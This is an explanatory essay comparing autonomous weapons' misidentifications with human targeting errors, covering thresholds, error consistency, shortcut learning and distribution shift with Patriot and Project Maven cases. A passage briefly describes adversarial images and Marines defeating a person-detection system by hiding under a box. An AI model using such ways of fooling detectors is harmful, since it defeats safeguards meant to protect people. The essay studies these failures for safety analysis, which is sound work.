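# How the perception errors of autonomous weapons differ from human targeting errors

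## What a targeting error is, for a person and for a machine

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Land mines fit this definition, as do the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Newer kinds use cameras and trained software to identify vehicles or people. All of them can strike the wrong target, as soldiers always have. Some roboticists expect machines will one day make fewer such mistakes than soldiers, and many people think this would be enough to morally justify using them. Critics reply that the machines' errors differ in kind because one flaw repeats in every copy of a weapon, some misidentifications make no sense to any human, and an enemy can cause errors deliberately.

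Weapons of this kind have already selected and killed people in Ukraine. According to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters with no operator link toward the front line near Bakhmut in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" at the site. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes another case, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

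### From sensor to strike

A soldier on a ridge is watching a road through binoculars when she notices something moving. She thinks it is a military truck, judging by its shape, its color and the behavior of the people around it, and she is fairly sure. Her rules of engagement set how sure she must be before firing. She can fire, wait, radio for information, move closer or let the truck go by. If she is wrong, she can usually say what misled her, such as a ladder on the roof that she took for a launch tube.

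A drone with a camera goes through similar stages by other means. The camera produces a grid of numbers, one set for each point of the image. In the detection step, software marks a region of the grid that probably contains an object. A classifier, which is a trained model, then assigns what the sensor sees to a category, such as "tank" or "civilian car", with a score that is typically between 0 and 1. The output for one object might be 0.93 for "tank", 0.05 for "civilian truck" and 0.02 for everything else. Somebody has set a threshold before the flight, say 0.90. The score for "tank" exceeds it, so the drone attacks.

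Engineers train the model to recognize a tank by showing it many labeled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, not by writing down what a tank looks like. In an April 2026 report, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts this with older systems such as the Patriot air-defense missile, which run on fixed if-then rules. Engineers can trace a Patriot error to the rule that produced it, but they often can't trace a trained model's error in this way.

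A score of 0.93 means a 93 percent chance that the object is a tank only if about 93 of every 100 objects with that score are tanks in the conditions where the system is used. Testing can establish this for the test conditions. ARI warns that in a different environment, a targeting model will produce confident but wrong outputs.

### What the threshold trades

Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them enemy tanks and 900 civilian trucks. The figures below are invented, but any imperfect classifier behaves roughly this way.

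| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Trucks attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% |

Raising the classifier's threshold for identifying a tank means the weapon attacks fewer trucks by mistake but misses more tanks, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better classifier or sensor reduces both kinds of error, so someone has to decide how many missed tanks to accept for each truck spared.

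That decision can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a lawful target, *W* the harm of attacking a civilian by mistake, and *M* the harm of letting a real target go. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* for attacking and *p* × *M* for holding fire, so attacking does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). Someone who thinks a mistaken killing is nine times as bad as a missed target should set the threshold at 0.90, and someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad should set it at 0.99. The soldier on the ridge weighs the same harms in seconds, and for her *M* may include her own death.

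The share of civilians among the dead depends on who is on the road as well as on the threshold. If the drone flies over 10 tanks and 990 trucks with the same classifier and 0.90 threshold, it now attacks 8 tanks and about 10 trucks, so more than half of its attacks hit civilians.

Anyone who quotes a weapon's error rate has chosen what to count the errors against. The US Army deployed Patriot batteries for the 2003 Iraq war expecting heavy missile fire, but almost everything that flew over them was friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, gives figures for the first 30 days of combat of nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in that war, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. That can be correctly described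 as about one error per 20,000 sorties, which sounds excellent, or as two friendly aircraft lost for nine missile attacks.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Much of the targeting software that militaries now use is decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve but does not fire weapons. The best-known case is the US military's Project Maven, whose algorithms pick out objects of interest in drone footage. People then decide what to do about them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, does not count such tools as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes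 mines.

A person using a decision-support system has a chance to catch a wrong score before it leads to a strike, but in an autonomous weapon the score threshold is the last check unless a supervisor is watching and steps in.

A human reviewer may not catch the machine's error. When a Patriot system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on the Army's studies of the 2003 incidents, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and intervening when it goes wrong. A misidentification by the machine is therefore still a machine error when a human approves the strike. Accuracy figures for a decision-support system also reflect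 the errors its human reviewers caught, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the same classifier would be if it fired without review.

### Errors that are not errors of perception

Civilians also die in attacks where every person and sensor identified the object correctly. The ICRC distinguishes several things that must all work in an autonomous weapon: the target profile (the general description of what the weapon should strike), the sensor, the software that acts on the sensor's data, and the accuracy of the strike. Human attacks fail at much the same points.

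Bad intelligence is a false belief that somebody held before the attack. For example, a target list names a building as a barracks, but the building became a clinic last year, and the pilot hits it as listed. Bad rules allow attacks on targets that they should exclude. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. The classifier would be correct that these are utility trucks, and the mistake would lie with whoever decided that this was enough to justify a strike. In a guidance fault, the weapon or its crew picks the right target, but the missile lands somewhere else.

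A perception error is a narrower kind of error, in which a person or machine misclassifies what the eye or sensor detects. If it leads to an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, the attack is a wrongful engagement. "Wrongful" here describes what happened to the victim and leaves open whether anyone is guilty.

Real targeting errors are seldom easy to classify as human or machine. On March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. The Royal Air Force inquiry blamed the firing rules and the battery's autonomous operation as well as the misidentification. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The friend-or-foe signal that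 should have marked the Tornado as British never got through. Brookings points out that working radios or a working signal might have prevented the deaths even if the Patriot had classified targets no better. A count of "machine errors" that includes cases like this depends heavily on how the person counting assigns the cause.

### What the law asks of the attacker

Two duties in the law of war bear directly on misidentification, and neither sets a permitted error rate. The first, distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or who are wounded and out of action. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat that person as one. The second duty, precautions in attack,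 is to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

Both duties fall on people. The ICRC argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The soldier on the ridge has to verify only one truck, but the person who launches the drone has to verify a category of trucks before any of them appear.

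The categories a classifier can learn do not match the legal ones well. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands moves in some respects like a soldier about to shoulder it and fire, and sensor data might not separate the two. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses his legal protection while he is doing so, but one who steals them to sell keeps it, and a camera cannot record the motive. Objects such as submarines are easier to identify, since a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. For these reasons the ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

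### The argument from fewer errors

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case on the other side in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He is convinced that robots can behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that fewer noncombatants would die as a result. In outline, the argument is that killing a civilian by mistake is a grave harm, so a commander ought, other things being equal, to prefer a weapon that does it less often than soldiers would under the same conditions.

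Arkin gives six reasons to expect the lower rate, and four of them concern perception. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain. In the formula above, its own destruction adds little to *M*, so its threshold can be higher than a frightened soldier's. Robots will have sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and they can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His other two reasons concern conduct. Robots feel no anger or fear, and they could report abuses by the soldiers beside them.

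Arkin's evidence on the human side is also mostly about conduct. He relies on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The survey measures cruelty and attitudes. It does not show how often soldiers who are trying to tell a fighter from a farmer get it wrong, which is the figure we would need to compare perception errors. On the machine side, Arkin presents his argument as conditional, and he lists software that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can among the "daunting problems remaining".

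Some opponents would reject it even if the condition were met. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow recounts the dispute between Arkin and his critics. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but finds it strong enough to support a ban regardless of how often the weapons err.

A different objection is that the number of wrongful engagements matters but is not enough, because an error rate is an average and does not show how the errors are grouped. Suppose two forces have the same error rate of ten wrongful engagements in a thousand. In one, ten patrols make mistakes over the course of a year, each for a different reason. In the other, ten drones with the same software attack ten trucks of one relief convoy in a single morning.

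The rate also doesn't show whether anyone can understand the errors, which affects whether a commander can foresee them or an engineer can fix them. Nor does it show who caused them. A rate measured on a test range holds only if nobody is trying to fool the weapon, but in war, the ICRC notes, hacking, spoofing and other deceptions make these systems inherently less reliable than in peacetime. An enemy who finds an input that fools the weapon can raise the rate at will. Brookings draws a similar conclusion from the Patriot cases, that AI changes the nature of error in war and how far anyone can explain it.

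None of this refutes Arkin by itself. Soldiers sometimes err in clusters too, give poor accounts of their own mistakes and fall for decoys. A critic therefore has to show that machines do worse than soldiers on these counts, by enough to outweigh the lives a lower error rate would save.

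## Why machines make misidentifications no human would make

A soldier might mistake a ladder on a truck's roof for a launch tube, and other soldiers can imagine making the same mistake. Classifiers make such mistakes too, but they also make alien errors, which are misidentifications that no competent human looking at the same scene would make. These errors come from how classifiers learn, and even a model that is more accurate than people can make them.

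### Learned shortcuts

Training only pushes a classifier's outputs toward the labels, so the classifier can learn to use any pattern that helps predict them, whether it is the gun barrel, the color of the ground or a watermark in the corner of the photograph.

Suppose an army photographs most of its tanks on a firing range and most civilian trucks in towns, so that 95 percent of the tank pictures show dirt and 95 percent of the truck pictures show pavement. A model that used only the ground and not the vehicles would be right 95 percent of the time. Real models combine many cues, but they could easily give the ground heavy weight. Engineers usually test a model on pictures held back from the same collection, where relying on the ground works just as well, so the measured accuracy is excellent. Then a farmer parks his truck in a plowed field, and the model outputs "tank" with a high score.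 A soldier might misidentify the truck for some other reason, but not because it is parked on dirt.

Many models recognize a cow in a grassy field but fail to recognize one on a beach, a well-known example that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) repeat in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that models can rely more on such shortcuts as they become more accurate. They had people play an online game in which they marked the parts of a picture that help to identify the object, then compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each model's output. The closest match, from a model of middling accuracy, captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models matched people less well because they drew more on things like background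 textures and watermarks.

Background is evidence of what an object is, because tanks are more common on firing ranges than in supermarket parking lots. People use context too, but a model that picks up thousands of faint statistical cues will often be right where a person would have to guess. Relying on those cues can produce both high average accuracy and strange failures, so a good test score does not rule the failures out.

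### Texture against shape

In 2018 most researchers assumed that image classifiers worked roughly as people do, by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made the pictures with software that repaints one image in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 object categories, using only originals that all four tested models had classified correctly.

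People in a laboratory saw each picture for three tenths of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right answer. When their choice matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, then a standard model, matched the shape 22.1 percent of the time, and the other three models ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent. People classified the elephant-skinned cat as a cat, while ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant. These percentages exclude a substantial number of pictures for which people or models gave an answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture, but the gap is far too large for those exclusions to explain.

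The cause was mostly the training pictures. All four models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, and texture alone is nearly enough to sort them. A model restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. This model classified images by shape 81 percent of the time. It was also more accurate than the original on every kind of image distortion they tested except blur.

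That result is eight years old, and models have since closed this gap. Jaini and colleagues measured 87 percent for ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, and 99 percent for a classifier they built from the image generator Imagen. People averaged 96 percent. If texture had been the whole difference between human and machine vision, these models should make the same mistakes as people. To check this, researchers need a way to compare mistakes one picture at a time.

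### Error consistency

Two observers can both be 90 percent accurate and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that separates the cases. Both observers classify the same set of images, and on each image they agree if both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement will happen by chance, so the measure, written κ (kappa), subtracts it:

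κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 90 percent of images and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they should agree on 82 percent. If they agree on 86 percent, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

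If two observers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, chance alone would make them share 10 of those errors, and a κ of 0.22 means that they share 30. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when the two observers are equally accurate, κ can also be read as the share of images on which one might as well have copied the other's result, while answering independently on the rest.

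On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average error consistency (κ) of 0.331 between one person and another. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, barely above chance. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a model that other researchers had designed to imitate the primate visual system. The two models therefore resembled each other in their errors far more than either resembled a person, or than people resembled one another.

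The human figure of 0.331 means that people are far from failing on the same pictures as each other, so a fair test of a machine is whether its errors differ from one person's more than another person's would.

Across a broader collection of 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, Jaini and colleagues obtained these values:

| Model | Choices that follow shape | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
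| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

The preference for shape more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, while κ rises by a tenth of a point and stays well short of the level that people reach with each other. Curing the texture bias did not make the errors human. (The table's κ for ResNet-50 is higher than 0.068 because the images are different, and values from different image sets are not comparable.)

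κ has weaknesses that matter for weapons. It ignores what the wrong answer was, so a person who takes a bus for a van and a machine that takes it for a missile launcher count as agreeing. It also depends on accuracy. Suppose a soldier is right 90 percent of the time and a weapon 99 percent, and the soldier also fails on every image that the weapon gets wrong. The weapon then fails nowhere that the soldier succeeds, yet κ cannot exceed about 0.17, because the soldier makes so many errors that the weapon avoids. A low κ is thus weak evidence of alien errors when one observer is much better than the other. Klein and colleagues point out that published comparisons often paired people with models of very different accuracy, which pushes the human-machine values down.

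They also found the measure noisy. With 400 images, the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier comparison. When they recalculated that comparison with proper margins for 52 models, people still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. Many differences between models fell within the margin of uncertainty, so the differences between adjacent rows of the table above deserve little weight.

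### Whether better models err more like people

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 image models and 19 people. Models trained on billions of web images have already seen most ordinary distortions, such as blur, so the researchers invented six that almost never occur online. One rebuilt the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covered the object with pasted image patches. The best models matched or beat the best person on nearly all six, but their κ with people still ranged from about 0 to 0.4, the same range as for older models. The researchers concluded that the models had become better than people without becoming more like them, probably by using cues such as background pixels.

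*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat more favorable picture. It compared 31 models after sorting distortions by how much each one reduces human accuracy. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, came closest to human error patterns under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, an older family, made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion but very different ones under severe distortion. Under mild distortion, several models also came near the human level in how often they gave the same wrong answer as a person, so some misleading cues fool both people and models. Overall, though, agreement between humans remained "a ceiling that no model approaches". The vision-language models in this study, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old.

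The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on describing 200 pictures, half of them film frames showing complicated social situations. The 2017 model saw a frisbee where there was none and mistook a doorway for a mirror. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no errors in detecting or recognizing objects, and their descriptions were about as good as the best human ones. They did equally well on another 100 pictures that had never been online. One of the few errors came from an earlier Gemini model, which mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun, as a nervous soldier also could. The recent models still tended to rely on different parts of the picture than people do. However, 200 pictures are too few to reveal a rare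 failure, and a widely used weapon would constantly encounter rare scenes.

Tests built to be hard for machines show much larger gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on 85 visual puzzles, some of which involve counting shapes. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can assemble scattered visual cues into a whole figure. The best model scored 88 percent to people's 71 in one family of tasks, but 18 percent to their 89 in another. Both studies used only a handful of human participants, and neither set of puzzles resembles a battlefield, but models that fail nearly all the puzzles people find easy are making errors that people would not make.

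Some machine and human errors overlap. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that most of the impossible scenes that tricked people also tricked the models. But the models did much worse than people overall, and a model that fails often will share most of people's errors even if it doesn't perceive scenes as they do. The models' accuracy also varied widely with the kind of object in the scene, while people's hardly changed.

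Better models make far fewer errors, but the errors that remain have not reliably become more like human errors. When Linsley and colleagues trained models to rely on the regions that people had marked in their game, the models' decisions moved closer to human ones. Developers would have to train for this similarity deliberately, since more data and higher accuracy do not seem to produce it. It is also unclear how much the results for the largest models apply to drones, because a drone that works without a data link must run its classifier on a small onboard computer and so probably carries a much simpler model than GPT-5.5.

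### Military examples

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) make the best-known argument for human control based on errors no human would make. They cite image classifiers that labeled school buses ostriches and turtles rifles after researchers changed a few details in the pictures. They argue that a human operator would never make such a mistake. They accept that autonomous weapons might one day match or even surpass conscientious soldiers on average, but a weapon with a better average could still make a disastrous error in a situation its designers did not foresee, and a person who must approve each attack would act as a "fail-safe".

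The researchers altered the pictures in their examples on purpose to fool the classifier, which makes them adversarial inputs, covered in a later section. The turtle classified as a rifle is more worrying than the bus classified as an ostrich, because a drone that takes a bus for an ostrich will leave it alone. The argument doesn't depend on deliberate tampering, since learned shortcuts can produce strange errors without it.

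In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which Marines tried to approach a system that detected people. Some got past it by hiding under a box. Any human sentry would wonder why a box was moving, but the system had probably learned what walking people look like and had not learned to recognize signs that a person might be inside something. The Marines were trying to fool it, but they didn't need to know how the software worked. The system missed people rather than wrongly attacking them, so nobody would die by mistake in such a case, but both kinds of error reflect the same narrow learning.

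The Patriot battery's attack on the British Tornado shows that how strange an error looks depends on what the observer can see. Nobody who could see the aircraft would have called it an anti-radiation missile, but the crew on the ground had little information besides the system's classification. "The same scene" in the definition of an alien error therefore has to mean the scene itself, because a person who sees only the machine's label will make the same error.

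### Whether strangeness is a moral defect

An autonomous weapon might make fewer misidentifications than soldiers do, but stranger ones. Critics can argue that this strangeness is itself a reason to object to the weapon, because it makes supervision ineffective and prevents civilians from protecting themselves by behaving harmlessly.

The point about supervision is only half right, because strange errors are the easiest to catch when a person reviews each attack. If one of the two observers in the example, each 90 percent accurate, is a machine and the other is its reviewer, a κ of 0.22 means both are wrong on 30 images in 1,000. Both would be wrong on 100 if their errors coincided completely, and the reviewer would then add nothing. This supports Amoroso and colleagues' case for a human fail-safe, but it makes the strangeness of the machine's errors an advantage of the combined system.

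The benefit depends on the reviewer looking at the scene, not just the label. The US Army changed its practice after the 2003 shootdowns. According to Brookings, by 2020 Patriot crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile. A reviewer also can't safely rely on software that explains the classifier's output. In an experiment described by Amoroso and colleagues, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labeled it a truck, but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky.

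No one reviews each attack by an autonomous weapon, so the commander who decides where and when to activate it has to anticipate its errors. This is harder when the errors are unlike human ones. She can often guess what will confuse a tired soldier at dusk by imagining herself in his place, but she can't do that with a classifier. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that humanlike failures are more predictable and therefore more acceptable.

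A commander can't plan around errors she doesn't foresee, and strange errors are often hard to foresee. Testing can reveal some that she would not have imagined. If engineers find that a weapon mistakes buses with wet roofs for missile launchers, she can keep it on the ground when it rains. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research whom Brookings quotes, wants developers to separate "known unknown issues from unknown unknown issues" largely for this reason.

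Civilians also lose a way to protect themselves. People who live near soldiers learn to slow down at checkpoints, keep their hands in view and stay away from military convoys. These habits work because civilians can guess what a soldier will take for a threat. If a classifier gives weight to the texture of a roof or the color of a field, civilians have no way to know it, so they can't make themselves appear harmless. Everyone in the area loses this protection, including the great majority whom the weapon never attacks.

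Civilians can't always avoid human targeting errors, even when those errors are intelligible. The passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 could have done nothing to save themselves. Mistakes that make sense to soldiers also tend to harm people who look like fighters, such as young men or farmers carrying long tools, and who can't easily avoid the resemblance. A machine with stranger errors might spread the danger more evenly, but that depends on the machine, since the shortcuts it uses to identify targets could just as easily put the owners of one kind of truck at greater risk.

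Two weapons could kill the same number of civilians by mistake, through errors equally easy to foresee and avoid, even if one mistakes shovels for rifles and the other reacts to a pattern of shadows. The victims would be equally innocent and suffer the same harm, so the strangeness of the second error would make no difference to them. It may still matter to their families, who can at least judge whether someone was careless when a shovel is mistaken for a rifle. How far anyone is to blame for a strange error is a separate question.

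The difference between understandable and baffling mistakes seems too small to outweigh lives. If soldiers would kill ten civilians through understandable mistakes and a weapon would kill six through baffling ones, a person who preferred the soldiers only because their mistakes made sense would accept four more deaths. A critic has a better case if the strangeness of the weapon's mistakes gives reason to doubt the figure of six. Engineers would have measured it on scenes they thought to include in the test, and people are least likely to think of the scenes that trigger such mistakes.

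## What happens when a model meets a theater of war it was not trained on

A weapon's measured accuracy applies only to conditions like those of the test, and an army can't always choose where it fights next. Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the conditions it operates in, can make an accurate classifier inaccurate without any change to the software. Learned shortcuts make this worse, since a model that identifies tanks partly by the dirt around them loses that cue when snow covers the ground.

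### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the scenes look different from those in training, but the correct labels stay the same. For example, a model trained only on desert pictures may not recognize a tank under snow. A new camera or a steeper viewing angle can have the same effect.

In label shift, each kind of object looks the same as before, but the mix changes. Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. An army tests it near a front line, where 30 percent of vehicles are military, and then uses it around a city, where 2 percent are. Out of 1,000 vehicles in each place:

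| | Front line | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 300 | 20 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 285 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 14 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 49% |

The classifier is equally good at telling the vehicles apart in both places, yet around the city about half of its alarms are false.

An engineer who knows the new mix of military and civilian vehicles can correct for this without retraining the model. Suppose that near the front line, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. Before anyone looks at a vehicle, the odds that it is military are 21 times lower around the city (2 to 98 instead of 30 to 70), so the same score there means odds of 9 to 21, or a probability of 30 percent. To restore the probability to 90 percent, the army would have to raise the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.995. But this correction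 depends on an accurate estimate of the mix, which can change within an hour if refugees fill a road.

In concept shift, the same appearance means something different. In one war, white pickup trucks with equipment in the back might nearly all belong to fighters, while in the next they belong to aid agencies and farmers. The meaning can also change while a weapon is in the air. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists changes after launch in the surroundings and in the context for using lethal force among the possible causes of failure. For example, a ceasefire could begin ten minutes after launch without changing how the trucks look.

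More images of the new theater help with covariate shift, and a new threshold helps with label shift. Neither solves concept shift, which requires a person to change the target category or call off the attack.

### The Air Force test and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When it then had to search for several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

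The 90 percent was the program's own confidence while it was getting most answers wrong. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop to 25 percent is unknown. His numbers were also rough. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case doesn't show which change caused the errors.

The figures for Project Maven, the US military's decision-support software, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Kyiv Independent's summary says that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times says the same data cover objects in general, with accuracy dropping below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither gives a figure for soldiers in snow, so we can't tell how much snow would also reduce human accuracy. If the figures cover only tanks,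 they measure how often Maven missed a tank but not how often it mistook a civilian truck for one, which is the error that would kill civilians if the same software fired without review.

In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, said its algorithms did worse when the military moved them to new theaters. The developers began with drone video from the Middle East. Once the algorithms worked reasonably well in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, and accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognize tanks or objects in snow and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They began to recover after the US military gathered new satellite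 images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models.

This is good evidence that shift can ruin a real military system and that retraining can at least partly repair it, but weaker evidence about how machines compare with people. Manson says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because it had no human baseline.

### Tests on aerial images from new regions

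WILDS, a public benchmark from around 2020, collected distribution shifts that occur in real use rather than simulated ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that techniques for protecting models against artificial distortions gave little or no consistent benefit on real shifts. Larger training sets helped somewhat, but even 1,000 times more data was far from enough to close the performance gap.

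*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, reports the closest recent test to a drone looking for vehicles. The researchers trained four standard detectors to find cars in aerial photographs, either from New Zealand or from a public collection called DOTA, and tested them on photographs of Utah. The images had the same resolution, so a car covered about as many pixels in each. The detectors scored between 50 and 71 on AP50, a scale from 0 to 100 on which a detector scores higher by finding more cars with fewer false alarms. General-purpose detectors that search for any object named in words scored only 9 to 18.

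Fang and colleagues then looked for a quick way to adapt the detectors. Each Utah training image was labeled only as containing a car or not, which takes much less time than marking where every car is. An image generator used these labels to produce artificial Utah scenes with the cars' positions marked, and the researchers trained new detectors on them. Scores rose to between 67 and 76. Five existing methods that adapt a detector using unlabeled local images usually scored lower than the same type of detector without adaptation. Even crude local labels therefore seem to help a lot.

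Other tasks show smaller losses. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three models to sort aerial photographs by type of scene. The models were right on 97 to 99 percent of images held back from the same collection, but on 88 to 93 percent of images from a second collection and 84 to 91 percent from a third. Models that look for new or demolished buildings seem to do worse in unfamiliar places. In *FOTBCD* (2026), two models trained on geographically narrow collections scored only 0.30 and 0.34 on a set covering France, on a scale where 1 means that the predicted and actual changes overlap perfectly. Broader training data helped in only one of two cases. A model trained on the French set scored 0.70 on one of the narrow collections but 0.30 on the other.

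How much a model's performance drops in a new theater depends on the task and on how far the new images differ from the training images, and it is often hard to tell which difference matters. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes existing aerial benchmarks because they can't separate the causes. An army that knows its model's score fell 10 points in one new country therefore has little basis for predicting the drop in the next.

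### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar images

A person who sees an unfamiliar vehicle can say "I don't know what that is". A standard classifier has no such answer available. It computes a raw number for each category it knows, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides by the total:

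score for "tank" = *e*^(tank) / (*e*^(tank) + *e*^(truck) + *e*^(other))

Suppose a clear picture of a tank produces raw numbers of 6 for "tank", 3 for "truck" and 1 for "other". The score for "tank" is about 0.95. A picture of a harvester, which resembles nothing in the training data, then produces 4, 1 and −1. Every number is lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so the score for "tank" is again about 0.95. Converting the raw numbers to scores removes the evidence that the harvester matched every category poorly.

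Training doesn't correct scores that are too high on unfamiliar images, because it adjusts the model's scores only on the images that engineers supplied.

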